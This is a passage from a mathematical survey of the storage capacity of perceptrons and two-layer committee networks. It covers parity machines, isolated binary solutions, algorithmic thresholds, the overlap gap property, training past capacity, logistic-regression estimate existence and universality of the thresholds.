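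The formula describes growth with d but does not predict actual values well in small networks. At d = 3 it gives 5.3, while the calculation with one step of symmetry breaking gives 3.0. Stojnic remarks that d would have to be astronomically large for the √(log d) behaviour to be visible. The lifted bound is lower than the counting bound for every d, but it still grows like log d in the limit. This proved rate is faster than the predicted √(log d), though the gap between them widens slowly.

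### Multiplying votes instead of adding them

A parity machine has the same hidden layer as a tree committee, but it outputs the product of the hidden signs. Flipping one hidden sign therefore always flips the output, whereas in a committee it does so only if the vote was close.

The counting bound is the same for both networks, since it does not depend on how the votes are combined. For the parity machine it is nearly exact in wide networks. Monasson and Zecchina put the capacity at

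α_c ≈ ln d / ln 2 = log₂ d,

the same leading growth as the upper bound.

The parity machine differs from the committee because its solutions don't share the lean that caused trouble for binary weights. In a committee of three, each neuron's vote agrees with the majority three quarters of the time, which gives the solutions such a lean. In a parity machine, reversing all the weights of any two neurons leaves the product of the neurons' outputs unchanged, so each neuron's weights average to zero over the solution set, as they do in the symmetric binary perceptron.

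Without a lean, the typical volume of a wide machine's solution set stays close to its average of 2⁻ᵐ up to capacity. Each cell has a volume of about d⁻ⁿ, so the solution set contains about dⁿ · 2⁻ᵐ cells, and this number falls to one at m = n log₂ d. The committee's typical volume eventually falls much faster than 2⁻ᵐ, because the exponent contains α² instead of α.

For three hidden neurons, the calculation with one step of symmetry breaking predicts that the parity machine can store about 5 points per weight, compared with 3.0 for the committee. This is slightly below the counting bound of 5.42. Assuming replica symmetry leads to an even larger error here than for committees. *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons* gives 10.37 for the parity machine with three neurons, nearly twice the counting bound. We can recover this number from the average squared distance a triple must move to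 make its product positive. Half of all triples have a negative product, and the shortest move that corrects one takes the entry closest to zero across zero. The smallest of the three squared entries has mean 0.193, so the average over all triples is 0.0964, and its reciprocal is 10.37.

### When every neuron reads every input

A fully connected committee has d times as many weights as a tree with the same inputs. Giving all its neurons the same weights lets it store at least 2n points, but that is only 2/d points per weight. It can store more only if its hidden neurons differ from one another.

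Urbanczik's calculation, which uses one step of symmetry breaking, predicts a capacity per weight of

α_c ≈ 16/(π − 2) · √(ln d) ≈ 14.0 √(ln d)

for a wide fully connected committee. This is about 2.75 times the tree's value. A tree's hidden neurons read different inputs, so their votes are independent of one another on random data. In the fully connected network, the weight vectors can point slightly away from each other, and at capacity they do so to the point where they add up to almost nothing.

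Urbanczik explains the committee's advantage by comparing it with a single neuron whose weights are the sum of all the hidden weight vectors. If the hidden vectors are at right angles to one another, this neuron gives the same output as the committee on about 80% of random inputs, however many hidden neurons there are, so the committee behaves largely like one neuron, whose capacity is limited. If the hidden vectors sum to zero, the single neuron's weights are all zero, and for a wide committee no other single neuron predicts the output better than guessing. Forcing the hidden vectors to be at right angles would reduce the capacity per weight to that of the tree.

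These predictions again apply to extremely wide networks. When load is measured per weight, the counting bound for a fully connected committee satisfies the same equation as the bound for a tree. For d = 1,000, the expression 14.0√(ln d) gives 37 points per weight, but the bound is about 15. The expression exceeds the bound until d reaches about 10³⁶, so the corrections it omits must be large and negative at any realistic width.

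### Sign neurons and smoother ones

The unlimited growth of capacity with d depends on the jump in the sign function. If the hidden neurons output their weighted sums directly, a tree of any width computes the sign of one large weighted sum. Stojnic proved in *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) that the tree's capacity then remains 2, the value for a single neuron.

Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, are an intermediate case. According to replica calculations in *Solution space and storage capacity of fully connected two-layer neural networks* (2024), the capacity of a tree of ReLUs stays finite as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity, whereas the capacity of a tree of sign neurons diverges. A ReLU has no jump, so a small change in its weights changes its output only slightly. The pressure from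 the data therefore grows like 1/θ², as it does for one neuron.

The limit is finite for such activations, and Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, calculated its value using Parisi's complete hierarchy of overlaps. Earlier replica calculations for wide trees had stopped at replica symmetry or one step of replica symmetry breaking, and Stojnic's fully lifted theory had given results compatible with up to two steps. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, describe the new threshold as exact. "Exact" here refers to the complete hierarchy and does not imply a proof.

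Sign neurons have no finite threshold at infinite width, so this work does not change the value for small committees. Monasson and Zecchina conjectured in 1995 that symmetry breaking in these networks becomes continuous as the load rises. If so, the figure of 3.0 for three neurons is an approximation, because it allows for only one step of symmetry breaking.

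## Can training find the weights when they exist?

For one neuron with real-valued weights, training can find them at every load below capacity. Linear programming does so in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the data set. Rosenblatt's original training method, the perceptron rule, is simpler and also works:

1. Start with w = 0.
2. Look for a flipped point with w·x̃ₖ ≤ 0. If there is none, stop.
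3. Otherwise replace w by w + x̃ₖ and go back to step 2.

An update raises w·x̃ₖ by the squared length of x̃ₖ, which helps that point but may spoil others, so it is not obvious that the rule ever stops. Albert Novikoff's 1962 proof compares two quantities. Suppose that some unit vector u has a margin κ > 0, so that u·x̃ₖ ≥ κ for every k, and let R be the length of the longest input. Each update raises u·w by at least κ, so after t updates

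u·w ≥ tκ.

An update also changes the squared length of w by 2w·x̃ₖ + |x̃ₖ|². The first term is never positive, because the rule only adds points that w gets wrong, so after t updates

|w|² ≤ tR².

Since u has unit length, u·w cannot exceed |w|. Therefore tκ ≤ R√t, which gives

t ≤ (R/κ)².

The proof holds for any data set that a neuron can fit, but the bound depends on the best margin, which Gardner's formula gives for random data. With one point per weight, the best margin is about 0.47. An input of n plus and minus ones has length √n, so the rule stops after at most about n/0.47², or 4.5n, updates. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 points, that is at most about 4,500 updates.

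Close to capacity, the best margin is about 0.31(2 − α), so the bound grows without limit, like 10.2n/(2 − α)², as the load α approaches 2. It is about 960n at a load of 1.9 and 100,000n at 1.99. The rule may stop much sooner than this. Linear programming is guaranteed to take only polynomial time right up to capacity.

### Almost all binary solutions are isolated

With binary weights, neither method is enough. Linear programming can find weights between −1 and 1, but its answer usually contains fractions, and rounding them may put some points on the wrong side. Searching the binary vectors directly is difficult because almost every solution is far from all the others.

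Physicists predicted this isolation, called strong freezing, from replica calculations that began with Krauth and Mézard. In October 2026 Gong and Li proved it for every positive load and every margin. For each load there are constants δ, c > 0 such that, with high probability, all but at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn weight flips.

Neighbouring solutions are rare because flipping even one weight changes all m of the sums w·x̃ₖ, each by an amount of order one. In a typical solution these sums are spread over a range of order √n, so about √n of them are close enough to zero for one flip to make them negative. The new vector is a solution only if none of them becomes negative, which has probability about e^(−c√n).

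Changing more weights gives more candidate vectors, but each is less likely to fit the data. For Gaussian inputs, two binary vectors that differ in k weights disagree on a random point with probability about (2/π)√(k/n). If one vector fits all αn points, the probability that the other does too therefore shrinks exponentially in √(nk). The number of vectors at distance k grows only like e^(k log(en/k)). When k/n is small enough, this growth is too slow to offset the falling probability.

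In this calculation, we choose a weight vector first and then draw data to fit it. Extending the conclusion to a typical solution of a typical data set was harder. Earlier proofs for the symmetric binary perceptron relied on the number of solutions Z staying close to its average, which it doesn't do for the ordinary neuron because of the lean.

Gong and Li avoid the problem by estimating the fraction of solutions with a close neighbour directly. That fraction is at most a sum over pairs of nearby vectors w and v, in which each pair contributes 1/Z if both are solutions and zero otherwise. The proof then has three steps:

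1. Replace the number of data points by a Poisson variable with mean m. Each data point allows some set of binary vectors and excludes the rest. With a Poisson number of points, the numbers of points that allow each particular set are independent of one another. Requiring w to be a solution then only removes the points that exclude w, and leaves the other counts as they were.
2. Given that w is a solution, an extra data point can only remove solutions. It makes v less likely to survive and can only make 1/Z larger. The FKG inequality, a general result about quantities that depend on independent variables in opposite directions, shows that the survival of v and 1/Z are negatively correlated. The average for the pair is therefore at most the average of 1/Z for w alone, multiplied by the probability that v survives.
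3. Add up the pairs. The contributions of 1/Z for single solutions sum to at most one, so Z drops out. Going back to exactly m data points costs a factor of at most 3√m.

GPT-6 proposed the Poisson step while the two mathematicians were trying to extend an earlier version of the theorem. For Gaussian inputs and zero margin, the result is that the expected fraction of solutions with another solution within δn flips is at most

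3√m · Σ (n choose k) e^(−α√(nk)/π), summed over k from 1 to δn.

At a load of 0.5, this bound is tiny when δ is below about 0.0003. With a million weights, a typical solution therefore has no other solution within about 300 flips, and the nearest one may be farther away.

### Rare clusters that algorithms can reach

Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that an efficient algorithm can train a neuron with binary weights at loads below 0.005, even though its solutions are far apart at every load. Researchers often associate this kind of separation with the failure of known efficient algorithms. Solutions also separate into distant clusters in random logical formulas and random graph colouring, but only when there are enough conditions per variable.

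Kim and Roche's algorithm takes majority votes in several stages. Suppose we instead set every weight at once to the sign of the matching coordinate of h, the sum of the flipped points. The sums w·x̃ₖ/√n then have mean √(2/(πα)) and standard deviation about one, so at a load of 0.1 only about 0.6% of the points are on the wrong side. The algorithm leaves some weights free in the first stage and uses them later to repair such errors.

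In 2015 Carlo Baldassi and four co-authors proposed, based on replica calculations, that algorithms succeed in such cases because they end up in rare regions where solutions lie close together, rather than at the isolated solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that at small loads there is a cluster of solutions in which flipping one weight at a time leads from any solution to any other, and they gave a majority algorithm that finds solutions in it. The most distant solutions in this cluster are nearly as far apart as possible. Gong and Li's theorem implies that such clusters can contain only a vanishing share of all solutions.

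The explanation also requires isolated solutions to be hard to find, and two results from 2026 support this. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, consider algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly. If such an algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, then after a small random change to the data, its new output would be an isolated solution near the old one. The new data set would then have exactly one solution near the old output with probability close to one, which a correlation inequality rules out.

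The argument limits a stable algorithm's chance of finding an isolated solution to about 84%, so it does not rule out a stable algorithm that finds one 80% of the time. But if a stable algorithm finds some solution with high probability, its chance of finding an isolated one tends to zero.

*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) gives a stronger bound for online algorithms, which read one coordinate of every data point at a time and must fix the corresponding weight before reading the next coordinate. At every load, the probability that such an algorithm ends at an isolated solution tends to zero.

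When only a few weights remain, at most one way of setting them can lead to an isolated solution, because two solutions that differ only in those weights would be too close together to be isolated. To reach an isolated solution, the algorithm would have to set every remaining weight correctly without knowing the coordinates still to come. Li and Schoenbach show that the algorithm can hardly do better than treating each of these coordinates as if it came next, and that this rarely leaves exactly one way to finish.

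### How close algorithms come to capacity

*The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) determines the exact limit for online algorithms, which fix the weights one by one. As they do so, each data point has a running total that must finish above zero. If the algorithm chose signs without using the data, these totals would follow random walks. It can choose signs that push the totals upwards, but the mean squared push per point is at most 2/(πα), a bound that shrinks as the number of points grows.

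In the limit, each total becomes a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with an added push that may depend on its past. Let E be the smallest mean squared push that guarantees a finish above zero. The threshold is then

α = 2/(πE).

A computer-assisted proof places E between 1.736 and 1.944, so the threshold lies between 0.327 and 0.367. The upper limit applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time, because the restriction is on the order in which they receive the data.

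The gap between this threshold and capacity depends strongly on the margin κ. For large positive margins, both are close to 2/(πκ²), so working online barely reduces the number of labels that can be memorised. For very negative margins, capacity exceeds the threshold by a factor of order κ².

Algorithms that read all the data first can use linear programming differently. In *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024) let each weight range from −1 to 1 and look for the vector that extends farthest in a random direction while meeting all the conditions with some margin. Many of its weights are exactly −1 or 1. A random walk then rounds the others, using up the spare margin.

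In *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, Zhang and Li (2026) solve the linear program repeatedly before rounding. After each step they fix the weights that have reached plus or minus one, lower the required margin a little, and choose a new random direction. Their theorem predicts how many weights each step fixes and how much margin remains. Evaluating this prediction numerically indicates that the method succeeds at a load of 0.60.

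Message-passing algorithms estimate each weight's average over the solutions, much as the TAP equations do. Zhang and Li report an experimental limit of about 0.74, and *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* gives 0.75 to 0.77 for the best available methods.

#### Diffusion-based solvers

Diffusion models generate images by gradually turning noise into a sample. Straziota, Baldassi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*, use the same idea to sample weight vectors. They start with a vector h = 0 and give each solution w a probability proportional to e^(h·w). At each small step, they average the solutions under these probabilities, then add a small multiple of that average and some random noise to h. As h grows, the probability concentrates on a single solution. If every average were exact, each solution would be equally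 likely to be the one selected.

Approximate message passing estimates the averages, but for binary weights its estimates become inaccurate at every positive load. According to the replica calculation, the correct overlap eventually jumps to near one. This jump happens because typical solutions are isolated, and the algorithm misses it because it follows the overlap continuously from a low value.

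Straziota and colleagues therefore sample solutions non-uniformly. They multiply each solution's sampling weight by the squares of all its sums w·x̃ₖ, which makes the weight very small if some points are almost on the boundary. A few flips can put such points on the wrong side, so solutions without them are more likely to have neighbours. The calculation predicts that fair sampling from the new distribution works up to a load of about 0.65.

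The same weighting also improves Monte Carlo search, a simpler method that changes the weights at random and tends to keep the changes that improve the score. Straziota and colleagues start with a softened penalty for mistakes and gradually turn it into the new weighting. This works up to a load of about 0.55 if the number of passes over the weights grows in proportion to n. Ordinary simulated annealing, which gradually lowers the chance of accepting worse weights, fails quickly as n grows.

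For comparison, these are the loads reached at zero margin:

| Method for binary weights | Load | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes in stages | 0.005 | proof |
| One linear program, then rounding | 0.1 | proof |
| Online algorithm | 0.327 | computer-assisted proof |
| Monte Carlo with the new weighting | 0.55 | experiments |
| Repeated linear programs, then rounding | 0.60 | theorem with numerical evaluation |
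| Diffusion with the new weighting | 0.65 | replica calculation |
| Best heuristic methods | 0.74–0.77 | experiments |
| Capacity | 0.833 | computer-assisted proof |

### The overlap gap property

No proof rules out an efficient algorithm that works all the way to 0.833. The available proofs exclude particular classes of algorithm, and most use the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, this means there are two numbers a < b such that, with high probability, no two solutions have an overlap between a and b. Proofs about algorithms usually need the same to hold when the two solutions come from different but correlated data sets.

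To see how this limits an algorithm, suppose we gradually replace a data set with an independent one and run the algorithm at each stage. A stable algorithm's output changes in small steps, so its overlap with the first output falls gradually from one to a low value. At some stage the overlap must lie between a and b, which is impossible if every output is a solution.

Strong freezing does not imply an overlap gap. Freezing describes almost all solutions, but an overlap gap must hold for every pair, and even a rare cluster of solutions can contain pairs with the forbidden overlaps. So freezing at every load is compatible with efficient algorithms at small loads.

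The argument applies to stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. They include gradient descent, its noisy version (Langevin dynamics), approximate message passing with a fixed number of steps, and low-degree polynomials. Variants of the argument that consider many solutions at once give sharper limits and cover online algorithms. For the symmetric model, *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) used such arguments to show that stable algorithms fail at loads well below capacity.

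For the ordinary neuron, the gap between weights existing and algorithms finding them is clearest when the margin κ is very negative. According to Jo and Lee's summary, Li and colleagues proved that capacity is close to log 2/Φ(κ), while efficient algorithms reach loads of order 1/(κ²Φ(κ)). An overlap gap rules out stable algorithms once the load exceeds this by a factor of order log²|κ|. Between that point and capacity, weights exist but stable algorithms provably cannot find them.

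In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) found the exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the data. They proved it by analysing the trees of outputs that result from running the algorithm on data sets that share part of their randomness. The theorem covers scores that depend continuously on the sums w·x̃ₖ, but not the strict requirement that every sum be positive. Nobody has yet done the further large calculation needed to find the limit's value for the binary neuron at zero margin.

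Linear programming is outside this class. The optimum of a linear program is a corner of a region with flat faces, and a small change in the data can move it to a distant corner. Zhang and Li chose linear programming partly for this reason.

Some other problems have an overlap gap but are not hard to solve. Gaussian elimination solves random systems of linear equations in binary unknowns even when their solutions are frozen. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* cites a less algebraic example, finding the shortest path through a network. Near-optimal paths have an overlap gap, but standard algorithms find the shortest one efficiently.

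Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, proposes another way to locate the algorithmic threshold. He applies his fully lifted theory to the ordinary binary neuron, and in a later paper to the symmetric one. The second level of lifting gives the capacity. At higher levels, some of the theory's parameters are no longer in their natural decreasing order, and he conjectures that the theory's values then approach the limit of efficient algorithms. For the symmetric model with κ = 1, the capacity is 1.816 and the seventh level gives about 1.602. A replica calculation of where the rare clusters break up gives about 1.58. Stojnic also designed an algorithm whose performance comes close to his prediction. The agreement supports the conjecture but does not rule out a better algorithm.

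### Training committees

Finding weights for a committee can be hard even when the weights are real numbers. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one output neuron can fit a given data set. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every data set. For a single neuron with real weights, linear programming can decide it in polynomial time. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this worst-case hardness result does not make every training problem hard in practice.

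Random data can be easier. The arrangement that gave a lower bound of 4/3 points per weight for a tree of three neurons is also an efficient algorithm, because linear programming can carry out each step. Above 4/3, there are too few weights for this method to work, but other methods may get closer to the predicted capacity of about 3.0.

Gradient descent cannot train sign neurons directly. A small change in the weights usually leaves every sign as it was, so the number of mistakes stays constant and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore needs smoother substitutes. One can replace each hidden sign by a function such as tanh, and the error count by the cross-entropy loss, which for one point is

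log(1 + e^(−yΔ)),

where y is the label and Δ is the network's output before the final sign. This loss falls steadily as Δ moves towards the correct side.

A network that fits the labels with smooth neurons can fail when signs replace them. If three hidden neurons output 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, their sum is positive, but their signs sum to −1, so the network's answer reverses. Making tanh steeper during training reduces the mismatch but also brings back the flat regions where the gradient is close to zero.

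Gradient descent can fail below capacity even when the neurons stay smooth. Annesi and colleagues compared the calculated capacity of very wide tree networks with the largest load at which gradient descent succeeded. Zambon and colleagues describe the range between the two as a hard phase, in which solutions exist but gradient descent does not find them.

Zambon and colleagues explored the weights of such networks with a Monte Carlo method that uses gradients to make large moves. Near the threshold, the weights with low loss form a narrow region with many spikes. The spikes help gradient descent but can trap methods that sample the region evenly, although complicated paths still connect the spikes. At much lower loads, the region becomes broad, flat and easy to sample.

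## What happens to training once the data set is past capacity?

Past capacity, the perceptron rule never stops, because every weight vector misclassifies at least one point. In 1988, Gardner and Bernard Derrida studied how many points a single neuron with real weights must misclassify when the labels are random.

A crude method is to fit slightly fewer than 2n of the points by linear programming and leave the others to chance. Half of the others come out wrong, so the fraction of errors is about ½ − 1/α, which is 17% at a load of 3 and 40% at a load of 10. We can reduce the errors by choosing which points to leave out.

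### Giving up the worst points

The Gaussian comparison used to derive the capacity shows how much this choice matters. At zero margin, the comparison replaces the shortfalls of the m points with independent numbers max(g, 0), where g is a standard normal variable. Adjusting n weights can make up a total squared shortfall of about n. If a fraction η of the points may be wrong, we can ignore the largest ηm shortfalls, which are those above the level t with Φ(−t) = η. Counting only the shortfalls between 0 and t gives

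α = 1 / E[g²; 0 < g < t], where η = Φ(−t).

With no errors allowed, t is infinite and the load is 2.

Gardner and Derrida had found this formula by the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. Stojnic (2013), in *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors*, proved half of it, namely that at any load above the formula's value, more than a fraction η of the points must be wrong with high probability. His proof chooses the ignored points together with w in the outer minimum, and Gordon's theorem still applies. The true number of errors is therefore at least what the formula gives, and may be higher.

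The formula gives 0.24% errors at a load of 2.1, 3.3% at 3, 8.6% at 5 and 15.8% at 10. The error rate rises very slowly just past capacity. With 1,000 weights and 2,100 points, the data set is 100 points over capacity, but the formula predicts only about five errors. An average point adds ½ to the total squared shortfall, so the 100 extra points add about 50. The five worst points contribute nearly 10 each, so misclassifying them is enough to remove the excess.

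### Why replica symmetry fails

Below capacity, the average of two solutions is also a solution. Past capacity, two weight vectors may make equally few errors but on different points. Their average is guaranteed to be right only where both are, so it may make up to twice as many errors as either. The best weight vectors can therefore lie in separate regions, in which case a single overlap value cannot describe how similar they are to one another.

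Gardner and Derrida found that their solution was unstable at some loads. Stojnic reports that a 1994 correction by M. Bouten found it unstable at every load past capacity. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025), Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues proved replica-symmetric formulas for non-convex losses wherever a stability condition holds. The loss that counts errors violates that condition here.

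The problem also shows in the distribution of the sums w·x̃ₖ. The replica-symmetric solution has no sums between −t and 0, and the density jumps at −t. Points on either side of this edge are almost equally hard to correct, so a slight change in the data can change which of them to leave misclassified. In *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron*, Györgyi and Reimann instead use Parisi's continuous hierarchy of overlaps, because no finite number of symmetry-breaking steps gives a stable solution. In their solution, the density falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the gap.

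They propose that the continuous solution is exact, but do not prove it. It predicts nearly the same number of errors as the Gardner–Derrida formula. For a load of 1 and a margin of 1, counting any point that misses the margin as an error, the formula gives 13.1% and the continuous solution gives 13.6%.

Stojnic also lowered the bound on the load by putting the comparison inside an exponential, as he did for negative margins. At zero margin, these are the largest loads that each bound allows:

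| Fraction of errors | Gardner–Derrida formula | Stojnic's lifted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 10% | 5.71 | 5.59 |
| 15% | 9.23 | 8.50 |
| 20% | 15.53 | 13.08 |

The theorem behind the last column is rigorous, but the values again depend on a numerical optimisation.

For binary weights, OpenAI's free-energy formula in principle gives the smallest number of mistakes per weight at every load. With a penalty β for each mistake, −(log Z_U)/(βn) differs from this minimum by at most (log 2)/β, which vanishes as β grows.

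### The approach to one half

A neuron can always get at least half of the labels right, because reversing w reverses every output. As the load grows, it can do little better than that. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, proved that the gap between the smallest error fraction and one half is of order 1/√α. (Twice this gap is the Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory.)

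Their proof that the gap is at least this large uses Hebb's rule, which sets w to the sum of all the flipped points. Each point then adds its own squared length, about n, to its sum w·x̃ₖ, while the other points add noise with standard deviation about √(mn). The fraction of errors is therefore

Φ(−1/√α) ≈ ½ − 0.40/√α,

or 46% at a load of 100. The proof in the other direction uses the VC dimension.

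The Gardner–Derrida formula predicts a gap that shrinks only like α^(−1/3), so it becomes much too optimistic at large loads. We can confirm this by counting. The neuron can produce about 2 to the power m·h(1/α) labellings, where h is the binary entropy used for committees. Each of them is within a fraction η of errors of about 2 to the power m·h(η) others. To reach a typical labelling out of 2ᵐ, we need

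h(η) + h(1/α) ≥ 1.

At a load of 200, this requires at least 37.5% errors, but the Gardner–Derrida formula gives 36.7%.

*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) notes that only a solution with broken replica symmetry has the correct 1/√α behaviour. The paper leaves open whether the replica method can compute the constant multiplying 1/√α.

### Why the best weights are hard to find

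Linear programming can test for a perfect fit, but it does not identify which points to leave out. For 100 weights and 300 points, the formula predicts about ten errors. There are about 1.4·10¹⁸ ways to choose ten points out of 300, and testing each choice would require a separate linear program.

Györgyi notes in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* that minimising the number of errors is NP-complete. As with committees, this leaves open whether random instances are hard, but algorithms that improve the weights step by step do have difficulty with them. Györgyi attributes this to the landscape of the error count, which becomes increasingly rough past capacity.

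Györgyi and Reimann tested one such algorithm at a load of 1 and a margin of 1, with 500 and 1,000 weights. It repeatedly picks the point that misses the margin by the least and adds a small multiple of that point to w, because a near miss counts as a full error but should be the easiest to correct. After about a day on 28 computers, about 15% of the points still missed the margin. An earlier simulation by others had left 21%, and the theoretical value is 13.6%. The results for the two sizes were similar, so the small number of weights probably does not explain the gap between 15% and the theoretical value. The algorithm may have been stuck in a local optimum, although starting it from other weights did not help.

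### Minimising a convex loss instead

Practical training usually replaces the error count with a loss that is convex in the sums w·x̃ₖ, so every local minimum is a global one. Replica symmetry also holds, and *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) starts from fully proven formulas for the minimum loss.

For the square loss, ½(1 − w·x̃ₖ)² averaged over the points, the formula is simple. The m labels form a vector in m dimensions, and the n weights can reproduce only its projection onto an n-dimensional subspace. For random labels, that projection contains a fraction n/m of the squared length. The minimum loss is therefore zero up to a load of 1 and

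½(1 − 1/α)

beyond it. The threshold is 1 instead of 2 because the square loss asks every sum to equal one exactly, when a correct sign would be enough.

The weights that minimise the square loss can therefore make mistakes even when a perfect fit exists. They misclassify a fraction Φ(−1/√(α−1)) of the points, which is 16% at a load of 2 and 37% at a load of 10. The error at a load of 10 is slightly lower than with Hebb's rule or the crude method at the start, but far above the 15.8% given by the Gardner–Derrida formula.

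The minimum total hinge loss, where each point contributes max(0, 1 − w·x̃ₖ), is zero when a perfect fit exists and positive otherwise. This is because a point's loss is zero whenever w·x̃ₖ is at least 1, and we can lengthen any w that fits the data until this holds for every point. Past capacity, though, minimising the hinge loss is not the same as minimising the number of errors. A point far on the wrong side adds a large amount to the loss but only one to the error count, so it continues to affect the weights even when misclassifying it would give the fewest errors.

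### When logistic regression has an answer

The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−w·x̃ₖ)), is the cross-entropy loss of the previous section applied to one neuron. It is also the basis of logistic regression, one of the most common methods in statistics, which assumes that an input x has label +1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)),

where θ is an unknown vector of coefficients. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the w that makes the observed labels most probable, and so minimises the total logistic loss.

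If some w fits every label, logistic regression has no finite solution. Doubling that w lowers the loss at every point, and the total approaches zero only as w becomes infinitely long, so gradient descent can keep reducing the loss forever without converging. If every direction misclassifies at least one point, the loss grows without limit along every direction, so a finite w minimises it. (Borderline cases have probability zero with continuous inputs such as Gaussian ones.) Logistic regression therefore has a finite solution exactly when memorisation fails, and for coin-toss labels Cover's result puts this threshold at two points per dimension.

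Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold when the labels do depend on Gaussian inputs. They used the geometry of convex cones, but we can also obtain their formula from shortfalls. We first rotate the inputs so that θ points along the first coordinate. Let V be the first coordinate of a flipped input. The remaining coordinates say nothing about the label, so they behave like pure noise, and the comparison replaces their contribution to the sum with a normal number, as before. If a is the weight on the first coordinate relative to the length of the others, the shortfall is max(g − aV, 0). We can choose a to make the shortfalls as small as possible, so the threshold is

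α = 1 / min over a of E[max(g − aV, 0)²].

Without a signal, V is a standard normal variable independent of g. The difference g − aV is then symmetric with variance 1 + a², so the mean square of its positive part is (1 + a²)/2. This is smallest at a = 0, where it equals ½, so the threshold is 2.

With a signal, V is more often positive than negative, so a positive a reduces the average squared shortfall and raises the threshold. If θ·x has standard deviation 2, the true rule agrees with about 78% of the labels, and the formula gives a threshold, computed numerically, of about 2.9 points per dimension. The stronger the signal, the more data are needed before the estimate exists. In the limit of an infinitely strong signal, the true rule separates the classes, and no fixed number of points per dimension is enough for the estimate to exist.

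Unequal class sizes have a similar effect when the model includes a bias. If labels are assigned independently of the inputs and 90% of them are +1, the threshold is about 3.9 points per dimension. Candès and Sur checked this on simulated data sets of 4,000 points, using linear programming to test each for a perfect fit. A perfect fit existed in every run below about 3.6 points per dimension and in none above about 4.2.

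*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the transition to many other models for binary outcomes and to elliptical input distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

Even when the estimate exists, it can be badly biased if there are only a few points per dimension. Sur and Candès published a correction in 2019, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that it applies only on the side of the threshold where the estimate exists. On the other side, the equations behind the correction have no unique solution. Adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of w makes the minimum finite on both sides, but the result depends on the size of the penalty.

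## Do the thresholds hold for data that are not pure noise?

The capacities so far are for inputs with independent coordinates, usually Gaussian, and labels decided by fair coin tosses. Changing the distribution of the coordinates usually does not change the threshold. Correlations between coordinates usually don't change it either, as long as the weights are real and the margin is zero. The threshold changes when one label is much rarer than the other, or when similar inputs have to share a label.

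### Other kinds of noise

Theorists call a result universal if it does not depend on the details of the input distribution. For one neuron with real weights and zero margin, universality follows from Cover's count, which is the same for all points in general position. Binary weights and positive margins need a different argument.

A neuron uses an input x only through the weighted sum w·x. If the coordinates of x are independent and no single weight dominates, this sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, so the mean and variance of the coordinates are enough to approximate its distribution. The sums for several weight vectors are jointly close to normal, with correlations equal to the overlaps between the vectors. Gardner's calculation uses nothing else about the data, so input distributions with the same mean and variance should give the same capacity.

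*Sharp threshold sequence and universality for Ising perceptron models* (Nakajima and Sun, 2022) proves this for binary weights. The coordinates must be independent, with mean zero and variance one, and subgaussian, which roughly means that large values are no more likely than for some normal variable. The theorem covers every margin and also models such as the symmetric binary perceptron.

The proof follows the number of solutions Z as data points are added one by one. Each new point keeps some fraction of the current solutions. The average of the kth power of this fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen solutions all fit the new point, and by the central limit theorem this is nearly the same for every allowed distribution. However, log Z changes by the logarithm of the fraction, which would be hugely negative if one point removed almost all the solutions. Nakajima and Sun show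 that while exponentially many solutions remain, the chance that a new point leaves less than a fraction e^(−s) of them is at most e^(−s/C), for some constant C and a wide range of s. This is because such a large set must contain many weight vectors that are far apart, and a new point is unlikely to be on the wrong side for all of them.

The theorem shows that the thresholds agree but does not give their value. Shmalo gives the value at zero margin, so the threshold there is 0.833 for all these distributions. For real weights, Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for inputs of plus and minus ones at every non-negative margin, according to Ding and Sun.

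Universality fails if the inputs are too sparse. Suppose each coordinate is nonzero with probability 3/n. About 5% of the inputs are then all zeros, and no weights give such an input a positive sum. A neuron without a bias therefore fails at every load. Scaling the coordinates to variance one does not help, because the nonzero values then grow like √n and violate the subgaussian condition.

### Correlated coordinates

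Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. A simple model of such correlations is x = Az, where z has independent normal coordinates and A is a fixed invertible matrix. Then

w·x = (Aᵀw)·z,

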